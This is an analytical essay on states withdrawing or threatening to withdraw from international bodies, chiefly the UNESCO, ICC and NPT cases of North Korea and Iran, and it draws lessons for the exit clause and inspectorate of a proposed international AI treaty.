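The United States gave notice to UNESCO in December 1983 and left a year later. It objected to the organisation's growing budget and poor management, and to proposals for a "new world information order", which it believed would allow governments to control the press. Britain left at the end of 1985. The two countries had together paid nearly a third of UNESCO's budget.

UNESCO did change. Its director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, left office in 1987, and two years later the members adopted a communication policy that favoured the free flow of information. Britain returned in 1997. The United States waited until 2003, and President Bush announced the return in the same speech in which he asked the UN to confront Iraq. Helfer treats this as another case in which the United States came back after UNESCO dealt with its complaints. That seems right in outline, but nineteen years is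 a long time for a threat to work, and the end of the Cold War in the meantime also removed much of the quarrel.

A second dispute, at UNESCO, went differently. In 2011 its members voted by 107 to 14, with 52 abstentions, to admit Palestine. American law required the government to stop funding any UN agency that did so, and members knew before the vote that UNESCO would lose 22 per cent of its budget. After the vote, UNESCO cut its spending. The United States withdrew at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023, with Palestine still a member. In 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

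The United States had about the same financial weight in both disputes. In the 1980s it wanted better management and the end of a programme that many other members also disliked. In 2011 it wanted the majority to give up something they valued more than the money. A powerful state's departure can badly hurt an agency without changing its decisions if its members would rather accept the damage than concede.

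### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, so it can threaten a government's own leaders in a way the ILO can't. Under Article 127 of the court's statute, a member may leave on one year's notice, but it must still cooperate with investigations that began before it left, and the court can continue with any matter it was already considering.

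Burundi gave notice that it would withdraw from the International Criminal Court in October 2016, six months after the prosecutor began to examine killings by its security forces. The judges authorised a full investigation two days before the withdrawal took effect. The Philippines gave notice in March 2018, a month after the prosecutor began to examine President Duterte's war on drugs, and left a year later. The judges authorised that investigation in 2021, and in March 2025 the Philippine authorities, by then under a rival president, arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. Neither country had enough influence to make the court drop its inquiry, and leaving gave them little protection.

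South Africa and the Gambia also gave notice in 2016 and then cancelled it. A South African court held that the government needed parliament's approval, and the Gambian president who had wanted to leave lost an election. In both countries the one-year notice period gave domestic opponents time to reverse the decision.

A group of states did much better by threatening to leave together. In 2013 the court was preparing to try Kenya's newly elected president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and was already trying his deputy, William Ruto. Kenya's parliament voted to leave, and the African Union discussed a mass departure at a special summit. African states made up 34 of the court's 122 members. That November the members changed the court's rules to let an accused person attend by video link or be excused because of extraordinary public duties. Kenya remained a member. A year later the prosecutor dropped the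 charges against Kenyatta for lack of evidence and blamed Kenya for failing to cooperate.

Supporters of the African Union saw a court that had pursued only Africans and finally had to listen, while critics saw two politicians using their neighbours to avoid a trial. Both descriptions fit the facts fairly well, which makes it hard to rely on withdrawal as a check. The threat worked because the court could not risk losing a quarter of its members, and it would have worked equally well whether or not the court had done anything wrong.

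Smaller members of an AI treaty could copy the African states. A single country outside the governing council would probably be in Trinidad's position. But a group that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could do real damage by leaving together, because those countries supply the AI industry with essential machines, materials and memory chips.

### What do the statistics add?

The famous cases may be unusual, so it helps to know how often states leave. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 on, states left a treaty about once every ten days. But only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had lost even one member.

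Most of these exits had little to do with restraining anybody. Some governments were dropping obsolete agreements, and others were replacing an old treaty with a revised one. Helfer's count also leaves out threats and withdrawal notices that a state cancelled before they took effect, as the United States did over the Warsaw Convention. No such count could include the cases in which the check worked best, where an agency behaved well because it was afraid of losing a member.

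Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau (2010) studied withdrawal clauses in a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports their finding that 60 per cent of the treaties had an exit clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Helfer cautions that most of the sample is treaties between two states, and he suspects that the clauses are more common in treaties with more parties. The usual notice period was six or twelve months. It tended to be longer where the treaty faced an enforcement problem, meaning that each member would be tempted to break the rules while the others kept them. Arms control clearly creates that temptation, so the NPT's three months look short compared with treaties in general, while the twelve months in the MIRI draft are more typical.

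The best evidence on international organisations comes from the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), they use a dataset of 488 exits since 1914 and conclude that states often leave to get an institution changed, that leaving is costly, and that many departures are temporary. Their earlier book, *Exit from International Organizations*, covers 198 states and 534 organisations and also treats exit as a way of negotiating. This supports Helfer's claim that exit can be a form of voice, though a state that leaves to get a change may not succeed.

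Whether a threat to leave works seems to depend on who would leave. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* uses hazard models, which estimate how an event changes an organisation's risk of dying in a given year, to study withdrawals between 1815 and 2014. The departure of one ordinary member often made no difference to the organisation's survival, but several departures raised the risk of its death. When the dominant power in a region left, its departure could instead prompt reform and bring members back. These results fit the cases above, in which one small state had little effect and a group or a major power had a large one. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) notes that some institutions decay after the United States leaves while others hold up, which he attributes partly to whether other states take over the lead. An agency that expects another country to do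 so has less reason to give in to a threat.

The damage that withdrawal does to the leaving state is harder to measure, because that state may already have been on bad terms with the other members. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) deals with this by comparing members of the treaty with similar countries that had never joined it, both before and after the exit. For each year, he counts how many of the departing state's existing treaties the countries in each group ratified. If only the members ratify fewer of these treaties, and only after the exit, the exit is the likely cause.

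Schmidt identified 1,430 withdrawals between 1945 and 2010. He classed 572 as unilateral, meaning that one state left while the others remained bound, and studied the 222 in which the state was the first to leave its treaty. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the leaving state than the comparison group did. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, this means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and reached 9.8 per cent after four. Countries outside the treaty didn't change their behaviour.

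Leaving does real but modest damage to a state's reputation. The loss of 29 ratifications would matter to a cautious country that depends on trade and treaties, but hardly at all to one that expected to control the first superintelligence. The reputational damage therefore weakens the cautious country's threat to leave, but does little to restrain a country racing to build superintelligence.

Schmidt also found that the effect spread to other kinds of cooperation when a state left a security or economic treaty, which suggests that leaving an AI treaty could hurt a state more than the average exit does. But only nine of his 222 exits were from security treaties, too few to estimate how much more. He therefore looked closely at one of them, France's 1966 departure from the agreement governing NATO forces on its soil. France's allies had known it was coming but still reacted angrily and tried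 to punish France.

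## What happened when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

In March 1993 North Korea became the first state to announce its withdrawal from the NPT. It accused the IAEA's inspectors of working for its enemy, the kind of grievance that a right to leave is meant to address. But the inspectors had evidence that North Korea was hiding plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb.

### The missing plutonium

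North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise sell it power reactors. It then had eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force. Fischer (1997) recounts in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that North Korea took more than six years and tried to set political conditions first. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992.

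The following month North Korea declared its nuclear material and plants to the IAEA. At Yongbyon it had a small reactor, a nearly finished plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and a larger reactor under construction that could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. It showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had separated, in a single operation in 1990.

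The inspectors took samples. Plutonium's composition depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and the waste from each separation should match the plutonium it produced. By July 1992 the inspectors had found that the plutonium matched neither the fuel history North Korea had declared nor the waste. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and had more than it admitted, though the undeclared amount could have been grams or kilograms.

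Inspectors could have determined the amount from the other operations' waste. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures at Yongbyon. They were of a kind usually used to store nuclear waste, and North Korea had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage. Inspectors had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 but had seen only the part above ground. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea refused further access because the sites were military and because the agency had used information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, formally requested a special inspection, which can go beyond the sites a state has declared. The IAEA had never tried to use this power at an undeclared site. Its Board of Governors backed the request on 25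 February.

### The first notice

North Korea announced its withdrawal on 12 March. It gave two reasons. The first was that the United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a joint military exercise that North Korea called a rehearsal for nuclear war. The second was the conduct of the inspectors, against whom the government made several complaints:

- IAEA officials were relying on intelligence that the United States, a hostile power, had fabricated.
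- Inspecting the two sites would legitimise American espionage, and the Americans would go on to demand one military site after another.
- The agency had ignored North Korea's demand for an inspection of American bases in South Korea.
- It was putting pressure on North Korea while tolerating moves towards nuclear weapons by Japan and South Korea.

North Korea said its position would not change until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the IAEA's staff became impartial again.

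Blix replied the same day that the safeguards agreement remained in force during the three months' notice. North Korea still refused to admit his inspectors. On 19 March he called the accusations unfair, but offered to discuss arrangements that would ease military concerns if the inspectors could still take their samples. North Korea answered that it would not discuss a special inspection. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

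On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to "suspend the effectuation" of it. The IAEA held that North Korea was still fully bound, but North Korea claimed a "unique status" in a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994). It also argued, in a statement published by the IAEA, that its safeguards agreement had been effectively suspended since 12 June 1993. North Korea let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals.

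In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its small reactor so hastily that the IAEA could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. Its Board suspended most technical aid to North Korea on 10 June. Three days later North Korea left the agency, as the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994) records. North Korea claimed that leaving ended its duty to accept inspection, but the duty remained. When the United States proposed sanctions, North Korea repeated an earlier warning that sanctions would mean war, and Washington seriously considered an attack. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a deal, the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed on 21 October.

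### What the threat to leave achieved

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea stayed in the NPT and froze its reactors and its separation plant, with IAEA inspectors on site to verify the freeze. In return, a consortium led by the United States would build North Korea two modern reactors at a cost of about $4 billion. The country would receive 500,000 tons of heating oil a year until the reactors were ready. It didn't have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until much of the reactor project was complete. Fischer reports that people took this to mean inspectors would have to wait at least five to seven years to enter the two suspect sites.

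So the threat to leave did restrain the inspectors, but it kept them from doing their job. They asked for access to the two sites in February 1993 and still had not received it when North Korea expelled them almost ten years later. The threat also worked differently from the threats against the ILO and UNESCO, which suffered when their largest contributor left. The IAEA could manage without North Korea as a member. The United States made the concessions, because it feared what North Korea would do outside the treaty.

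Critics in the United States complained that North Korea was being paid to stop something it should never have started, and that other states would follow its example. Fischer replies that nobody offered a credible alternative and the price seemed worth paying if it ended a weapons programme. The freeze stopped plutonium production for about eight years, which the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* counts as a real achievement.

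### Leaving in a day

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea denied having admitted this. The consortium stopped its oil deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. It cut the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras between 22 and 24 December, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. They left on 31 December, according to Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

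On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had suspended its 1993 notice with one day left. It also claimed "total freedom from the binding force of the safeguards accord", according to its news agency in *North Korea Withdraws From NPT* (2003). The government said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons, but in February 2005 it said it had them, and it tested one on 9 October 2006.

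### Was the withdrawal valid?

The NPT's withdrawal clause does not provide for suspending a notice. If North Korea's reading were correct, any member could give notice, suspend it on the last day and then leave overnight at any time after that, so the notice period would no longer protect anyone. Bunn and Rhinelander note in *NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea's announcement left the Security Council a single day to respond.

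The more common view at the time was that North Korea had to wait three months from its new announcement, and so left on 10 April 2003. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) gave that date two days beforehand. But on 11 April Japan's chief cabinet secretary said that Japan had received no official notification and still considered North Korea a party, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003).

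Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, took a more lenient view. He argued that the clause contains a promise to give three months' notice, and that breaking it doesn't necessarily invalidate the withdrawal. In theory, a state that could show harm from the short notice would have a claim to reparation. The disagreement matters less now because the three months have long since passed, however they are counted.

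The dispute over North Korea's reasons is harder to resolve. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), they point out that if North Korea relied on its 1993 notice to avoid waiting, it also had to rely on the reasons in that notice. In 2003 North Korea complained that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and was targeting it for a pre-emptive strike, but the 1993 notice could not have mentioned either.

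Bunn and Timerbaev also find the 1993 reasons inadequate. The Team Spirit exercise was not extraordinary, because similar exercises had taken place many times and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They add that bias among the inspectors, even if real, did not seem related to the treaty's subject matter.

Their point about bias matters most for an AI authority, but it is the least convincing, because the NPT itself contains the duty to accept inspection. Still, two of the treaty's negotiators read the withdrawal clause this way, so the drafters of an AI treaty should not assume that the standard wording covers abuse by inspectors. If they want members to be able to withdraw over such abuse, they should state that in the treaty.

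Kirgis thinks the clause lets each party judge its own reasons for leaving, so the question is not whether North Korea's allegations were true. International law may require a party to judge in good faith, but the NPT doesn't appoint anyone to decide whether it has. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, takes a middle position. He finds North Korea's arguments unpersuasive and notes that it used the clause only after violating the treaty. But he doesn't think using the clause went against the principle that states must keep their agreements, because all the members had agreed to it. Kirgis's reading of the words "if it decides" seems better.

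### The nameplate

The members of the NPT have never settled whether North Korea is still one of them. The IAEA says it can't decide this because the agency is not a party to the treaty. At the 2005 review conference, the chair held North Korea's nameplate aside. UN documents continued to list the country as a party, with a note that its status was uncertain.

The International Peace Institute explains why governments have preferred this. If North Korea came back, they would have avoided the precedent of an official withdrawal. If they accepted that it had left, they would have two bad options. Doing nothing would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. Punishing North Korea would mean penalising it, without a clear legal basis, for using a right that the treaty grants. Accepting the withdrawal would also mean recognising a new kind of nuclear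 power, a state that had promised as a treaty member never to acquire nuclear weapons.

The uncertainty also let North Korea use a return to the NPT as a bargaining offer. In September 2005, in talks with its neighbours and the United States, it promised to return as part of a deal for aid and security guarantees, but it did not do so. An IAEA legal fact sheet updated in March 2026 still lists North Korea's 1992 safeguards agreement. Bernama (2026) reported that on 6 May 2026, during another NPT review conference, North Korea's ambassador to the UN said the treaty did not bind his country under any circumstances. Euronews (2026), covering the same conference, counted North Korea among the few countries outside the treaty.

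### Why inspection ended with membership

North Korea could claim to be free of the inspectors because its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992), remains in force under Article 26 only while North Korea is a party to the NPT. If the withdrawal was valid, it ended at the same time both North Korea's promise not to build weapons and its duty under that agreement to accept inspections, even of the plants and plutonium it had declared as a member.

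It makes some sense for inspections to end when a state leaves the treaty, because they exist to verify a promise the state is no longer making. But not every safeguards agreement works this way. In 1977, eight years before it joined the NPT, North Korea signed one that covered a research reactor and a small experimental facility. The 1992 agreement suspended those safeguards only while it was in force, so they presumably revived when it ended. This made little practical difference, because they covered none of the plants that could make plutonium for a bomb. The 1977 agreement still shows that drafters can tie inspections to equipment instead of to treaty membership.

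The inspectors left North Korea on 31 December 2002, eleven days before the withdrawal took effect even by North Korea's own reckoning, so Article 26 removed a legal duty but did not cause their departure. North Korea invited them back in 2007 to monitor a shutdown of its plants, then ended all cooperation in April 2009.

### Why the Security Council waited

The Security Council had the power to act throughout. Kirgis agrees with Bunn and Timerbaev that the Council could have treated even a lawful withdrawal as a threat to peace and imposed sanctions. In January 1992 its members had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and promised "appropriate measures" if the IAEA reported a violation.

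When the IAEA reported in April 1993 that North Korea had violated its safeguards agreement, the United States could not persuade China to support measures to keep North Korea in the treaty. On 11 May the UN Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply with the agreement. North Korea refused, and the Council left the matter to American diplomacy. The United States and North Korea then held direct talks, as China had wanted, and these produced the freeze on North Korea's nuclear program.

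In 2003 there was a second opportunity. The IAEA's Board referred the case again on 12 February, which left almost two months before the withdrawal took effect on the more common count. The Council met on 9 April, the day before the period ended, and its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern". Du Preez and Potter give several reasons for this weak response:

- China and Russia opposed the Council's involvement, and China blocked a critical statement on the grounds that it would complicate diplomacy.
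- The war in Iraq had divided the Council.
- Pakistan had a seat on it, although it was outside the NPT and some reports linked it to North Korea's missile and uranium programmes.
- North Korea had said it would regard sanctions as a declaration of war.
- The United States had helped to put the case on the agenda but did not press for action.

On 14 October 2006, only five days after the nuclear test, the Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures against threats to peace. The resolution imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and accept safeguards. North Korea tested again in 2009, and the Council imposed more sanctions. The notice requirement had given the Council time to act before there was a bomb, but its members didn't agree to impose sanctions until North Korea had tested one. By then sanctions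 had to make a government give up a weapon it already had, which is probably harder than persuading it not to build one.

### Grievance or bomb?

North Korea's complaint about the inspectors was partly true, because the IAEA had used satellite images from the United States, an enemy with troops across the border. Fischer regards this as a useful precedent for giving inspectors national intelligence. An AI inspectorate would need such intelligence too, since a government is unlikely to declare a secret data centre, and the inspected country could make the same complaint. Because North Korea's complaint was partly true, other governments had to decide whether it was protesting about the inspectors or hiding a weapons programme, and some of the evidence was available at the time.

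The first doubts came from material that North Korea itself had handed over. American intelligence could account for the inspectors' wish to enter two buildings, but not for the mismatch between the plutonium and the waste. North Korea said the inconsistencies did not exist. Laboratories in countries it trusted could perhaps have repeated the measurements to test the accusation of bias without anyone entering a military site.

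North Korea's response to Blix's offer of 19 March was also informative, because it refused to discuss the inspection at all. A state worried only about espionage had a reason to ask what limits he would accept. The refusal is not conclusive, because a government that feared an attack might refuse any access to a military site, and North Korea had put the country on a war footing a few days before giving notice.

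The safeguards agreement also provided ways to complain without leaving. North Korea could object to individual inspectors, ask the Board to consider a dispute, or in some cases take it to three arbitrators for a binding decision. In the letters of March 1993 that the IAEA published, North Korea's minister offered to consult but did not ask for arbitration. This omission counts only a little against him, because the Board could demand urgent access even during arbitration, and its finding that it could not rule out diversion was not open to arbitration. An honest state accused of hiding plutonium would therefore have had no independent body to turn to before the inspectors arrived.

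North Korea's motives are clearer from two later events. In June 1993 it suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, although the IAEA had not changed its inspectors or withdrawn its request. A fairer agency was evidently not North Korea's main aim. Then in May 1994 it destroyed the evidence in its reactor core. It had declared that reactor to the IAEA, so it could not plausibly claim to be protecting a military secret. This is the best evidence of concealment, but it came fourteen months after North Korea gave notice, long after a three-month notice period would have ended.

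Even then, other governments could not be sure what North Korea planned to do with its plutonium. In April 2003 du Preez and Potter still thought it might be bargaining for aid and recognition, or might have decided that it needed nuclear weapons to deter an American attack. The motives could also coexist, since a government that fears an attack has reason both to distrust inspectors who use its enemy's intelligence and to want a bomb.

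Another possible test of North Korea's good faith was whether it would accept different inspectors, as a state that objects only to a particular inspectorate should. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) reports that when North Korea left in 2003, it said it might prove through separate verification between the two countries that it was not making weapons, if the United States dropped its hostile policy. This was a large condition, and the White House said the same day that it would talk but not negotiate, so the statement revealed little. An unconditional offer would have been much better evidence of good faith. Samples from the two waste sites would have been the most useful evidence, but North Korea's threat to leave had kept the inspectors out of them.

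### Would a treaty without an exit have held?

If the NPT had contained no withdrawal clause, North Korea would have had a much weaker legal case. Its safeguards agreement would have stayed in force under Article 26, and every month without inspectors would have been a further breach. The members would also have had no reason to argue about whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty.

The inspectors probably would not have stayed even if the treaty had no withdrawal clause. North Korea refused the special inspection, restricted routine inspections, unloaded its reactor and expelled the inspectors, all while everyone but North Korea itself considered it a party to the NPT. The Security Council already had a breach to act on in 1993 and again in 2003, but it lacked the agreement of China and Russia, and removing the clause would not have changed that.

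North Korea tried and failed to leave the human rights covenant, which has no exit clause. That is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the covenant's committee only asked for reports, while North Korea might have had to give up its bomb if it had accepted the IAEA's inspections in full.

The withdrawal clause also helped other governments. North Korea's notice in March 1993 gave them the date when the treaty's restraints would end, and the deadline helped bring the United States into direct talks, which eventually led to a freeze on plutonium production. If North Korea had had no lawful way to leave, it could have stayed in the treaty and turned inspectors away without setting a date, much as it did between June 1993 and the Agreed Framework.

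## Has Iran's threat to leave the same treaty restrained its inspectors?

Iran has never given notice of withdrawal from the NPT, but its politicians threatened to for much of 2026, citing the conduct of the IAEA's inspectors among their reasons. By early December the threat had not changed what the IAEA was asking for. Iran had meanwhile kept the inspectors out of nearly all its nuclear sites without leaving the treaty.

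### From the first strikes to the bill

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If enriched further to weapons grade, which is about 90 per cent, that stock would be enough for ten bombs.

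The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by late June 2025 for their safety, as its Director General, Rafael Grossi, later told the Security Council (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). They returned to some undamaged sites later that year, including a research reactor in Tehran, but Iran kept them away from the bombed ones. A law passed by parliament now required every inspection request to go through the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, as foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei explained (ABNA, *Grossi*).

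Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. A month later a lawmaker announced a bill to leave the NPT, although parliament had not met since the strikes began, as Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported. In June the IAEA's Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. The same month Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60 days they had allowed for a final agreement ran out in August.

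On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight members abstained. Later that month 130 Iranian lawmakers called on parliament's presiding board to start the legal process of withdrawal. By 20 September the presiding board had received a bill marked for the fastest procedure, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) and Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. The Speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had to approve the bill before parliament could debate it.

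### The lawmakers' case and the replies

The 130 lawmakers gave four main reasons for leaving, which appear in Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*:

- International bodies had failed to protect Iran's nuclear facilities.
- Iran's enemies had attacked and sabotaged those facilities and assassinated its scientists.
- Iran had not received the help with peaceful nuclear energy that the NPT promises.
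- The IAEA's inspections had served espionage and political pressure.

They argued that Iran had gained no security by accepting the most intrusive supervision, and that the supervision had become "a tool for identifying and targeting the country's power components".

The timing of the attacks supports their argument. Israel's bombing began a day after the Board's finding in June 2025. The war of 2026 began a day after the IAEA reported new activity near the bombed sites, as Bloomberg's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*, published in Mint, points out. This doesn't show that inspectors gave anyone targets, since the world had known about the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow for years. Governments that had already decided to attack may have found the IAEA's reports useful as a justification, but an inspected country would have reason to worry about that use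 of the reports too.

The IAEA and Western governments reply that Iran still has to accept inspections. Grossi told the Security Council in October that his inspectors had for many months been available to return and that Iran was legally obliged to give them access. The agency's November report acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, but said the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. The European Union said it was "gravely concerned" by Iran's "complete suspension" of cooperation. The September resolution, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed, called on Iran to remedy its breach urgently and enter talks without preconditions.

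These replies are convincing about the legal duty, particularly because the original breach predates the bombing, but less convincing about the danger. President Trump told reporters on 4 September that the United States might hit Pickaxe, a fortified mountain site near Natanz, "very soon". Five days later his government voted to demand inspections that would reveal where Iran's surviving uranium was. Even a government with no plans for a bomb might hesitate to hand over that information.

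Only one of the lawmakers' four reasons concerns the inspectors' behaviour. The IAEA could respond to that one by guarding its information more closely, but it has no power to stop air strikes. An AI authority could face a worse version of this problem, because under the MIRI draft, members planning a strike could use its register of chips as a list of targets. A member that feared an attack would therefore have good reason to distrust even honest inspectors.

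The complaints also came from people with different aims. Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, the lawmaker who told parliament about the September bill, said that staying in the NPT brought "nothing but losses". Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است* summarises an article in which the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian says that Haji Deligani called the same month for nuclear weapons tests as soon as possible. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that the spokesman of parliament's national security committee had said in March that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons was unchanged. Other governments can't tell which man's aims an Iranian withdrawal would reflect.

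### Does Iran have the right to leave?

The lawmakers rely on the supreme-interests clause, Article X of the NPT. If Kirgis was right that the words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the departing state, Iran needs nobody's agreement to leave. It also has a better case than North Korea had. Bunn and Timerbaev rejected North Korea's reasons partly because military exercises were not extraordinary, but the bombing of nuclear plants under international inspection clearly was. The attacks also fit the clause's wording, "have jeopardized", because they have already happened.

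Opponents of an Iranian withdrawal would probably argue first that the events Iran cites don't relate to the treaty's subject matter, as the withdrawal clause requires. The NPT exists to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and doesn't promise its members protection from attack. Israel, one of the two attackers, never joined it. If bias among inspectors is unrelated to the subject matter, as Bunn and Timerbaev held, espionage by inspectors might not count either. Opponents could add that a state in breach of its safeguards obligations should not be able to escape them by leaving the treaty.

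Iran seems to have the stronger argument. Article III of the NPT requires inspection and Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, so an attack on inspected plants concerns both. Article X does not bar a state in breach from leaving. Even a lawful withdrawal could be dangerous for Iran, because the Security Council could still act against it, and Iran's enemies have twice attacked without waiting for the Council.

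### Has anyone changed course?

Iran's threat has not stopped the Board from acting. The Board passed both its 2026 resolutions after the March bill, the second of them two days after Iran had warned that it would retaliate. The best evidence that the threat had some effect is that the Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but took another fifteen months to report this to the Security Council. Fear of an Iranian withdrawal may have contributed to the delay, but so may the two wars and the talks with Washington.

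Grossi became more accommodating in the autumn. In early September he complained of "no engagement" from Iran. In November he proposed "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return step by step, though he still wanted verification without further delay. He may have been trying to keep Iran in the treaty. A simpler explanation is that his inspectors couldn't get in and he couldn't force Iran to admit them.

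Russia and China opposed the referral, disputed its legality and can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, therefore called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). But Russia regards the NPT as a cornerstone of global security and doesn't want Iran to leave, according to the Kremlin's comments in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*. If Iran left, it could lose some of the support that makes the referral harmless.

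Iran's leaders have directed the threat mainly at the United States. According to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said on 19 September that Iran had not decided whether to withdraw and that the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour. His terms for ending the war, none of which the IAEA can grant, were an end to hostilities on all fronts, the release of frozen Iranian assets and the lifting of the American naval blockade.

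The blockade was still in place on 1 December, when Ghalibaf threatened action over it, according to Global Times' *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026). The danger of another full-scale attack seemed to recede for a time in November, but Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) attributed that to the American midterm elections.

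### Why Iran has not given notice

Iran's position in late November was the same as in September. On 23 November Baghaei said that Iran was still a party to the NPT and had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). The same day Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of parliament's national security committee, said that withdrawal bills were ready and that parliament would pass one urgently once the state had made its decision, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The bills therefore let the leadership threaten to leave without committing itself, and they are not a sign that withdrawal is near.

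A threat to leave is credible only if the state would be better off outside the treaty, and Iranians disagree about that. Lawmakers argue that membership protected nothing. Mousavian, who wants Iran to stay, says that leaving and starting work on a weapon could make the country more vulnerable to attack before it had a deterrent. Iran would also lose legal and diplomatic protections that he considers valuable. The leadership's hesitation suggests that it shares some of his concern.

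The Professors' Basij, the academic branch of a state militia, has drafted a bill that would make the threat firmer. It would let the government withdraw from the NPT without a parliamentary vote if anyone attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The group's head describes this "automatic withdrawal" in ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی* and presents it partly as a deterrent. Iran would still have to give three months' notice under the treaty, and because the trigger is an attack, the bill would put no pressure on inspectors who misbehaved.

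### Keeping the inspectors out from inside the treaty

Iran also has less reason to leave because it has already escaped most inspections. The agency's November report described one visit, to the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Bushehr runs on Russian fuel, which may help explain why Iran still admits inspectors there. But Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's terms had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

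The IAEA therefore doesn't know how much of the enriched uranium survived, although it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. More than a year later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

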